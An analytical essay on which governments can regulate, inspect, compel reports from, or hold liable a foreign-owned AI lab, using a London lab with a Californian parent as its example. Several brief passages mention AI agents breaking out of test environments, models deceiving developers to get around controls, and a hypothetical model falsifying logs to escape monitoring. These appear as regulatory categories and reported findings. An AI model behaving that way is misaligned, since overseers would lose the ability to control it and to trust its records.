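Governments can also disagree about whether a company must hand over a file. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers of communication or cloud services under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

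A provider can ask a US court to cancel or narrow a demand for a customer's data if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. Britain's agreement, in force since October 2022, also lets British investigators send demands directly to American providers. Investigators still need a legal basis, such as a warrant, and the Act doesn't let them inspect foreign servers themselves.

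The CLOUD Act covers model weights only in some cases. If an independent British lab rents storage from an American cloud company, the weights are a customer's data and investigators could get them with a warrant. If Alphabet stores its own weights, it is not acting as a provider for a customer, so investigators would probably use an ordinary subpoena, which can also cover documents that a company controls abroad. In the 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.825 million for being slow to produce records from the Cayman Islands, although secrecy law there restricted their release. A warrant or subpoena gives investigators a copy of the weights, but neither lets the government order a company to cut off its staff's access to them.

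### Washington against London

Suppose the US government tells the Californian parent of the London lab discussed earlier to cut off all non-American staff from its model and withdraw the model from foreign customers, much as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The model's weights are in a third country, say Norway, and the British government wants the lab's researchers and British hospitals to keep their access.

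The parent can obey the American order without anyone in London doing anything. If it refuses, it risks fines of up to $1 million per wilful violation, and its managers risk up to 20 years in prison. A conflicting British order probably wouldn't excuse them. American courts have sometimes excused companies for what a foreign state forced them to do on its own territory, but the parent would be keeping the accounts open in California.

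A British minister could issue a direction under the 1980 Act. However, the Act applies to foreign rules about conduct outside the country that made them, and the parent would be locking the accounts from inside the United States. The Act also exempts foreign citizens and companies from punishment if they disobey a direction by acting outside Britain. The direction could stop the London company's staff from deleting accounts, but it would not bind the engineer in California.

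A British court would also struggle to do what the French court did in *Fruehauf*. The French administrator took over a company with workers, a factory and a customer, and a group of local directors had asked for him. An administrator would have less to take over at DeepMind Technologies, which has no employees or outside customers and may not own the weights. English company law also requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and the only shareholder of a wholly owned subsidiary is its parent.

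A hospital could sue for breach of contract, as Sensor's customer did. Since the *Ralli Brothers* case of 1920, English courts have refused to enforce a contract if performing it would be illegal in the country where it must be performed. If the contract required the parent to run the model in California, the American order might excuse the parent. If the parent had to run the model in Norway, the hospital would have a better claim, although many cloud contracts let the provider suspend service to comply with export law. Even if the hospital won, it would probably get damages rather than an order to keep the model running. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket company keep a loss-making shop open, partly because courts do not want to supervise a business.

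Where the weights are, and who runs the server, determines what else each government can do:

| Where the weights are | What Washington can enforce | What London can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's server in California | Locking or handing over the file | Fines and damages against the parent's British assets |
| Parent's server in Norway | The same, through remote access from California | The same, unless a Norwegian court helps |
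| Norwegian company's server | Orders to the parent to instruct the operator; possible export restrictions on the operator | A request for help from Norway |
| Server in Britain | Remote locking through the parent | An injunction to preserve the file; orders to whoever runs the server |

Norwegian courts would not have to enforce either government's order, since courts generally do not enforce another state's regulatory commands. A Norwegian judge could order a local operator to preserve the file while the parties argued over who owned it. But the operator might worry more about losing its supply of American chips than about defying a British minister.

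Britain's position is strongest if the weights are on a British server. A court could forbid the operator to delete them, and the London staff would be there to use them. But if the parent has encrypted the weights and keeps the key in California, nobody in Britain could run them even if the court preserved them.

Britain could still press Google to defy an American order, for example by threatening its British advertising business or its public contracts. That would invite retaliation from the United States, which has the larger economy, and would punish Google for a decision it didn't make. Britain would probably do better to ask Washington to exempt the lab's staff, arguing mainly that an American company needs those researchers.

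## Whose safety rules cover a model trained in one country and controlled from another?

A safety law has to identify who must obey it. It can apply to anyone who sells a model in the country, to anyone who develops one there, or to any developer above a certain size. The choice matters most when one company trains a model and another releases it. If a lab in London trains a model and its parent in California releases it, for example, the law may cover only one of them.

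### Laws that apply when a company sells a model

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Companies outside the EU have the same duties as those inside. Since Britain has left, London and California are both outside the EU.

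If the London lab trains a model and Google sells it in Europe as a Google product, Google is the provider. The lab has no duties of its own unless it releases a model in Europe under its own name. This seems right if the aim is to control release, because the Act binds the company that decides to sell.

Google has to document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and protect the weights. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

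The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, a large enough threat that the Commission has little need for inspectors in California.

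The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market, and it excludes models made solely for scientific research. If Google moved its London lab to Paris, the Act would give the EU almost no extra power over the lab's unreleased work.

China's rules also depend on where a service is offered. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion. Filing involves testing the model's answers against a long list of risks, many of them political. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

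Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China, so the measures don't bind the parent or the London lab. They also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Microsoft's researchers in Beijing can therefore train a model for use in Redmond without filing it, although China's data and export laws still apply to them.

### Laws that apply to large developers

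California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner.

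Because the revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, a lab with 30 staff and no sales becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a big enough training run, if it belongs to Alphabet. DeepMind Technologies would pass the test on its own accounts, but only because other Alphabet companies pay it for research.

California's SB 53 sets no location requirement for developers. Under its wording, DeepMind's London company could count as a developer alongside Google if its staff start the training run. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, so a British lab with no link to California would have a good defence. DeepMind's link is obvious, though California would find it much easier to enforce the law against Google.

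A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model at release. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, which Alphabet earns in about 80 seconds, so publicity probably worries the company more.

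New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The version the legislature first passed applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, including its $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue.

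Both are state laws, and the federal government may try to have them struck down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Britain tests models by consent

Britain hosts the lab but has no law on developing frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of powers to access models and halt deployment, and of controls on training and internal use.

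Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. By November 2025 it had tested more than 30, including some from Google DeepMind, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that these tests showed the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

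But AISI is not a regulator. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, and it doesn't settle what happens if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI also has an incentive to be tactful, since a company that dislikes its findings could stop sending it models.

The Labour government originally meant to change this. Its first planned bill would have required developers of large language models to submit them to AISI, according to Tech Monitor, but ministers delayed it in favour of a wider bill that would also cover copyright. Jones (2026) reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. A week later, when an MP asked about the reliance on voluntary commitments, a minister pointed to the rules that apply where people use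 AI, according to Westminster Brief.

In September the UK government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on mandatory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government prefers to seek an international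 agreement it calls the Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Britain's data protection rules already work by territory. They apply to a company's British office even if the computers that process the data are abroad. They cover personal data in a model's training set, but a model trained without personal data can still be dangerous.

### A model that stays inside the company

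| Law | What triggers it | Does it bind the London lab? | Does it bind the California parent? | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Only if it releases a model under its own name | Yes | Unclear |
| China's filing rules | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | No | Not while it offers no service there | No |
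| California's SB 53 | Training with over 10²⁶ operations, plus group revenue for the heavier duties | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a link to New York | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No | No | No |

Suppose researchers in London train a model on American computers, and the company never releases it but uses it to write code and design the next one. Companies now work in roughly this way. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter to the prime minister in which AISI wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seems to be speeding up development.

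The EU's position on such a model is unclear. The preamble to the AI Act exempts a company's own model if it serves only internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the binding articles put those duties on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The Commission could rely on the preamble, but Google would have the better argument from the articles.

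Britain, where the researchers work, has no right to be told that the model exists. California is entitled to a summary of the risks from the company's internal use of the model, but SB 53 keeps these summaries out of public records. California's Office of Emergency Services may therefore know more about the dangers of a model built in London than the British government does, although it has only the company's own assessment and no power to test the model.

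A model can hurt the public before the company releases it, especially now that models do more than answer questions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A thief could also steal an unreleased model's weights, and its flaws could carry over into the models it helps to build. A government that doesn't know about a model will struggle to prepare for an accident involving it.

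Britain could close much of the gap by regulating development on its territory. DeepMind's researchers are in London, and Parliament can impose duties on them and their employer. The committee writes that the firms in the United States and China that make most of the leading models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, which is true of most of them but not of DeepMind.

A good law would have to define "developing a model in Britain" by where people design and direct the training. A definition based on where the computers are would miss nearly everything DeepMind does. The law would also need to cover work shared between offices. If eight people in London and 80 in California build a model together, Britain can reasonably ask to be told about the project, but it has a weaker case for deciding whether the project goes ahead.

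### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, Google and other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These include being open about how they assess risks and explaining how outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments. The commitments have no publication deadline, and they let a company withhold information that is too commercially sensitive.

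Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without giving details of its safety tests. That August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise. According to TIME, the letter said the release set "a dangerous precedent", and its signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

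Google called the early version a "preview" and published a six-page summary, known as a model card, three weeks after that version appeared. Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a copy of Fortune's report, cites an expert who called the card "meager". It also quotes an earlier reply from a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

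Google's promise had no deadline, so the company could reasonably argue that it kept the promise by publishing its report three weeks after the preview. But millions of people can use a preview, and a report published afterward is much less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the release was safe. The AI Act would probably have settled this, because under the Act a company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whatever it calls the version.

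At the time, Demis Hassabis ran the lab from London, within easy reach of Parliament. That didn't help the signatories much, since they could embarrass him but had no law to enforce. The person who now oversees Gemini works in California, so even embarrassing them would be harder. A host country loses influence when the decision-makers leave, but it loses less if it never had any legal power over them.

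Parliament can still question a company's staff in Britain. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sent representatives to a hearing on 13 October 2026, where MPs asked how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But representatives in London may not have the authority to change the decisions they explain.

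### Google's responsibility team

In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026 news broke that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the change brings them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

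Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some people inside Google worried about the team's access and feared it would become less independent and worse at finding dangers in new models. These are predictions, and the people who made them may have had other reasons to dislike the reorganisation. A team outside the lab might find it easier to criticise a release, because its managers would no longer be the people trying to meet the launch date. This advantage would be greater if the new managers weren't responsible for the company's relations with governments.

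The move could matter to Britain even if nobody on the team relocates. Officials who want to know how Google judged a model would be talking to people who may have seen less of it, and whose managers are part of the parent's corporate organisation. AISI could partly avoid this by running its own tests on the model, as long as Google gives it access. A law could also require the London company to employ somebody in Britain who has full access to the test results and is legally responsible for what the company tells officials. No British law currently requires this.

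### Should the law regulate companies instead of models?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers, based on how much they spend on AI research or computing. They mainly object to thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with over 10²⁶ operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which performed better by using more computation on each answer. It also introduced o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered.

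Training compute is also hard to count. States could disagree about whether to include operations lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. A company could also arrange its work to stay just under the threshold. Annual spending is simpler to measure, and a law that covers the company can address risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or sells a training secret.

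This approach works well for regulating foreign-owned labs. If a law counts the whole group, the parent can't avoid the rules by training a model in one subsidiary and releasing it through another. The law can also cover the methods that London researchers share with California, whether or not they also send a model.

However, a company can make a capable model cheaply by distilling a better one, and might never reach the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose to rely on company-based rules alone, so a government could keep a second rule for small developers with dangerous models. A harder problem for Britain is that the duties would fall mainly on the parent company. Britain could fine Google's British businesses but couldn't inspect its offices in Mountain View, so a company-based law would help the home country much more than the host.

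### Can domestic law change what happens abroad?

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) think Britain could influence foreign developers without trying to police them all. Other countries might copy a good British law, or companies might follow it everywhere because one set of procedures is cheaper than several. They call this a "London Effect", after the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because of the size of the EU market.

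Under one proposal, British regulators would rely on safety checks by trustworthy foreign authorities where possible. As a backstop, the law would cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, and the government could act directly in an emergency. This looks like a limited version of the effects doctrine, since it would give Britain a claim over a model in California but no general right to supervise its developer.

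The limit may have little effect. If a model can help attack computer systems, harm to Britain is almost always foreseeable, so the clause could cover every frontier developer in the world. Relying on foreign authorities also works only if they have enough power over developers. The American government's scheme for seeing models before release is voluntary, and California's law doesn't provide for testing by the state. Still, Caputo and colleagues were advising on a bill they expected soon, and two years later even a vague clause would give Britain more than it has now.

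Reynolds objects that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States and China that a British law would do little to restrain it, and might leave Britain without access to the models it needs for its own defence. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2023 Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns, then launched it about a month later. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying away.

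But Britain can lose access to a model without passing any law, as it did when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. Reynolds's argument also applies mainly to laws triggered by sale. A company can avoid such a law by not selling in Britain, but to avoid a law on development it would have to move its researchers. If Britain regulated development, it would risk losing part of DeepMind.

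### Would the lab move?

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how governments and companies respond to each other's choices. A government adopts a local rule. The company complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity somewhere more lenient while still serving the same customers. If the company moves the activity, the government either tolerates this or extends its law abroad.

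Google Books is an example of a company successfully moving an activity to a country with more favourable law. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair use defence, and offered the service to European readers as well. The scanning might have broken European copyright law if Google had done it in Europe. Training an AI model is a similar step, and a company can do it wherever it has a data centre.

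Lancieri and colleagues also find that this kind of evasion is fairly rare, even for digital products, partly because companies know that governments can respond with extraterritorial rules. The United States did so with the CLOUD Act after Microsoft won its case about emails stored in Dublin. This response has political limits. If many countries extend their laws abroad, every company faces overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties, and a company's host country may want to protect it. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect a mixture of separate national rules and occasional cooperation, with neither the EU nor the United States able to impose its rules on everyone.

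A lenient country can gain from this, as Ireland did by attracting technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Britain could try the same with AI labs, and by having no frontier AI law it already does something similar. But the benefits are less certain when foreign parent companies control the labs. Google concentrated its AI leadership in California in 2026 even though California had a frontier AI law and Britain did not.

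That is one company's decision, and Google probably cared far more about speed than about SB 53. Still, it suggests that a modest duty to report on models and let AISI test them would matter little to a parent company deciding where its researchers should work. A duty to wait months for permission before each training run would matter more. DeepMind could already start its runs from an office in California, and the researchers it would most need there are the ones Google has been inviting to move.

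## Who must report and answer when something goes wrong?

Under the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, an AI incident is roughly an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a power cut or a violation of people's rights. The OECD uses the word "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The EU tries to align its reporting rules with the OECD's, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

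The theft of model weights fits these definitions badly, because it may hurt nobody for months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, excludes security breaches by outsiders.

After an incident, a company may have to report it, show investigators the evidence, and pay compensation or a fine. With a foreign-owned lab, these duties can fall on different companies in different countries. For example, a parent company in California may have to report an incident that only its engineers in London understand.

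### What the reporting laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines these by their results, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which Google signed, sets the deadlines. It also treats the theft of weights as a reportable cybersecurity breach, whether a person or the model itself copies them out. A company has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

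The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, and what the company has done about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. Much of that analysis would have to come from the people who trained the model.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). When they apply, the AI Office will receive many of the reports directly, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts it in charge of supervising most systems made by the same "undertaking" as their underlying model. The EU uses this term for a business that can include several legally separate companies. A product that Google builds on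 its London lab's model would normally count, even though two companies made it.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour
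- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to give the state three named contacts and details of their major owners.

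| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Serious harm; theft of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The provider, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm | Up to 15 days, less for the worst cases | The provider, to national authorities or the AI Office |
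| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of incident | 15 days | The company that trained the model, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours | The company that trained the model, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| UK data protection law | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | 72 hours | The company that controls the data, to the data protection regulator |
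| UK cyber bill | Cyber incidents at regulated companies | 24 hours, then a fuller report at 72 | The regulated company, to its regulator |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the theft of weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. On a plain reading, if terrorists stole a model that could help them build a biological weapon, neither law would require the developer to warn anyone until the weapon had injured someone. The EU code avoids this serious gap.

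Britain has no reporting duty specific to AI. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Shelby (2026). A frontier lab would be covered only if a regulator designated it or it ran its own data centre. The bill would set a two-stage deadline for reporting incidents, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*. It was due to reach its committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, and ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) did not expect it to have much practical effect until about 2028.

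Britain might not hear about an incident from California either. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office can choose to share the reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which could include the British government.

### Incidents before release

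Like the AI Act's other duties, the EU's reporting duty is unclear about unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. But *Recital 115*, a passage in the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for a report if a model's "development or use" causes a serious incident. A preamble can't create a duty, so a company that did not report an accident with an unreleased model would have a reasonable defence.

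The two American laws cover unreleased models, and their reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. If researchers in London found that an unreleased frontier model had been falsifying its logs to escape monitoring, California might be entitled to a report within 15 days, even if nobody had been harmed.

It is less clear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. SB 53 requires whoever trained the model to report. If the London company counts as the developer, the 15 days begin when its staff discover the incident. If only the parent counts, it could argue that they begin when someone tells its staff in California. A regulator would probably reject that argument if the two companies share a security team, as companies in the same group often do, but neither state law settles the question.

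### Who can see the evidence

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a general-purpose model can ask for its weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it. They can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can require the company to turn off logs that would record what they do. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

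For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. But it can only enter premises in the EU, not offices in London or Mountain View. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can instead fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $55 million a day.

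California and New York review the reports they receive, but neither state's law gives its reporting office the power to search a developer's premises. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what will happen after a report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

British investigators can get documents more easily from a foreign company's British subsidiary than from the parent. In the leading case, the Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering group, and wanted documents from the parent company in the United States. When an executive of the parent came to London for a meeting, officials handed her a notice demanding them. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the notice had no force, because Parliament had not given the office power to demand documents held abroad by a foreign company. The parent had no business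 of its own in Britain. Investigators could still demand whatever the British subsidiary held, and could ask the American government for help getting the rest.

### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

A parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's mistakes merely because it owns the shares. The two are separate legal persons, the principle that decided *Barcelona Traction*. But a parent can be liable for its own carelessness, including in how it supervises a subsidiary, and the UK Supreme Court has explained when in two cases.

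In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a Zambian mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the company's copper mine had poisoned their water. Vedanta argued that it owed the villagers no duty of care. The court found the claim against Vedanta arguable and let the case go ahead in England. It reasoned that ownership gives a parent the opportunity to control a subsidiary, and that liability depends on how far the parent used that opportunity. A parent might also owe a duty of care if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not.

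The court applied the same reasoning in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), brought by more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta over oil spills from a Nigerian subsidiary's pipelines. The judges rejected any presumption that a parent company is safe from liability if it only issues group-wide policies. They also thought the lower court was wrong to try to settle the facts before Shell had disclosed its internal documents. The test is how much of the relevant activity the parent managed, alone or with the subsidiary, and an organisation chart may not show this.

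Both judgments decided only that the claimants had an arguable case, not that the parent was liable, and Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. In the earlier case of *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal did hold a parent responsible for the asbestosis of a subsidiary's former employee, because the parent knew more about the dangers than the subsidiary did and had been involved in health and safety.

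These tests would often be easy to meet for an AI group. A parent that chooses the research agenda, supplies the computers and puts its own staff on the training team does much more than set policy. If a parent published a risk framework under California's SB 53 that covered its London lab's models, then ignored it, a claimant in England could cite the framework as a public promise to supervise.

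A parent company that supervises its lab closely takes on more legal risk than one that stays away, although close supervision may prevent accidents. This gives parents a reason to supervise less, but the effect is probably small in AI, because a parent that wants to sell the model can hardly avoid being involved.

A subsidiary doesn't control its parent, so it doesn't answer for the parent's decisions unless it took part in them.

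### If the lab made the error and the parent released the model

Suppose the London lab runs a flawed test and tells its Californian parent that a model is safe for medical use. The parent releases the model, and software built on it recommends a wrong dose that harms a British patient.

The patient could say that the parent was careless in releasing the model and the lab careless in testing it. The lab would answer that it never dealt with the patient and that the parent decided to release the model. That defence seems weak if the lab ran the test to inform that decision. The parent would answer that it reasonably relied on its experts. If the lab had warned of the danger and the parent had released the model anyway, the lab would have a much better defence and the parent a much worse one. The case could therefore depend on what the lab and the parent wrote to each other.

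The same group would probably pay whether or not the lab is a defendant, but suing the lab helps the patient bring the parent into the case. In *Vedanta* the claimants sued the parent in its home courts and used that claim to bring in the foreign subsidiary. English rules also allow the reverse. A patient with a real claim against the London lab could ask to add the Californian parent as a "necessary or proper party", and could also rely on having suffered the injury in England.

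The EU is making such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products, so developers can be liable as manufacturers without proof of carelessness (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a lab that supplied the model for its parent's product might be too. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, whose product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software. The United States has no federal statute on AI liability, so courts are considering the question, including in Florida's suit claiming that an OpenAI product is defective.

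Regulators' penalties are separate from compensation. Under New York's law, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't create a right for victims to sue. It also leaves a large developer free to argue that another company was responsible for the harm, so a parent company and its lab could each blame the other.

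### Governments that sought answers from abroad

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

Canada had no law requiring OpenAI to report the account, since its proposed AI act had lapsed when Parliament closed in January 2025. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa and was disappointed by what they offered. Within days OpenAI promised to lower its threshold for contacting the police and to set up a direct line to them. It also disclosed that the user had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town. Canada got an explanation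 and a change of policy from an American company, but this came after a mass killing and under intense publicity, and a minister probably could not get as much after a near miss.

The governments that acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had more legal powers to use. In early January 2026 users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and posted them on X, a social network in the same corporate group. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok until X gave assurances about safeguards. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot, then opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation, but said the law did not let it investigate images made in Grok's separate app. In mid-January X stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people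 to show them in revealing clothes.

French prosecutors obtained evidence more directly by searching X's Paris office in February. They also summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April, but he didn't attend. A government can search a foreign-owned company's office on its territory, but it can't make an owner who is abroad come in for questioning.

### A theft through the London office

The London lab from the earlier example has a parent in California and a server in Norway. In this scenario, the parent also trades on an American stock exchange and has signed the EU code. Over a weekend, a thief uses a London engineer's account to copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model from the server. The lab's security team notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, when it is 1 a.m. in California.

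| Time | What the companies must report | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Nothing | |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Nothing | Under the British cyber bill, a first notice if a regulator had designated the lab; under the state laws, a warning if someone had been hurt and more people were in imminent danger |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | A notice to the British data protection regulator if the thief also took personal data that puts people at risk | From 2027, a report to New York if someone had been hurt |
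| Friday | A stock exchange filing, if the parent decided on Monday that the theft was material to investors | The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security |
| Saturday | Probably nothing to the EU | A first report to the AI Office if the model was already on the EU market |
| Two weeks later | Nothing | A report to California if someone had been hurt |

The parent might have to tell its shareholders about the theft but might not have to tell any AI safety authority. In practice it would probably call the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the first day, because it would want their help. But it could delay those calls if it worried more about embarrassment than about the thief.

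To get the lab's logs, police in London can ask a judge to order it to hand over confidential business records. If they search the office, they can also require staff to produce electronic files accessible from there, which may include logs on the parent's servers. The parent could cut off that access from California first, though destroying evidence would be a crime. Norwegian police can seize the server itself. American prosecutors can subpoena the parent for anything it controls, including records abroad, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia.

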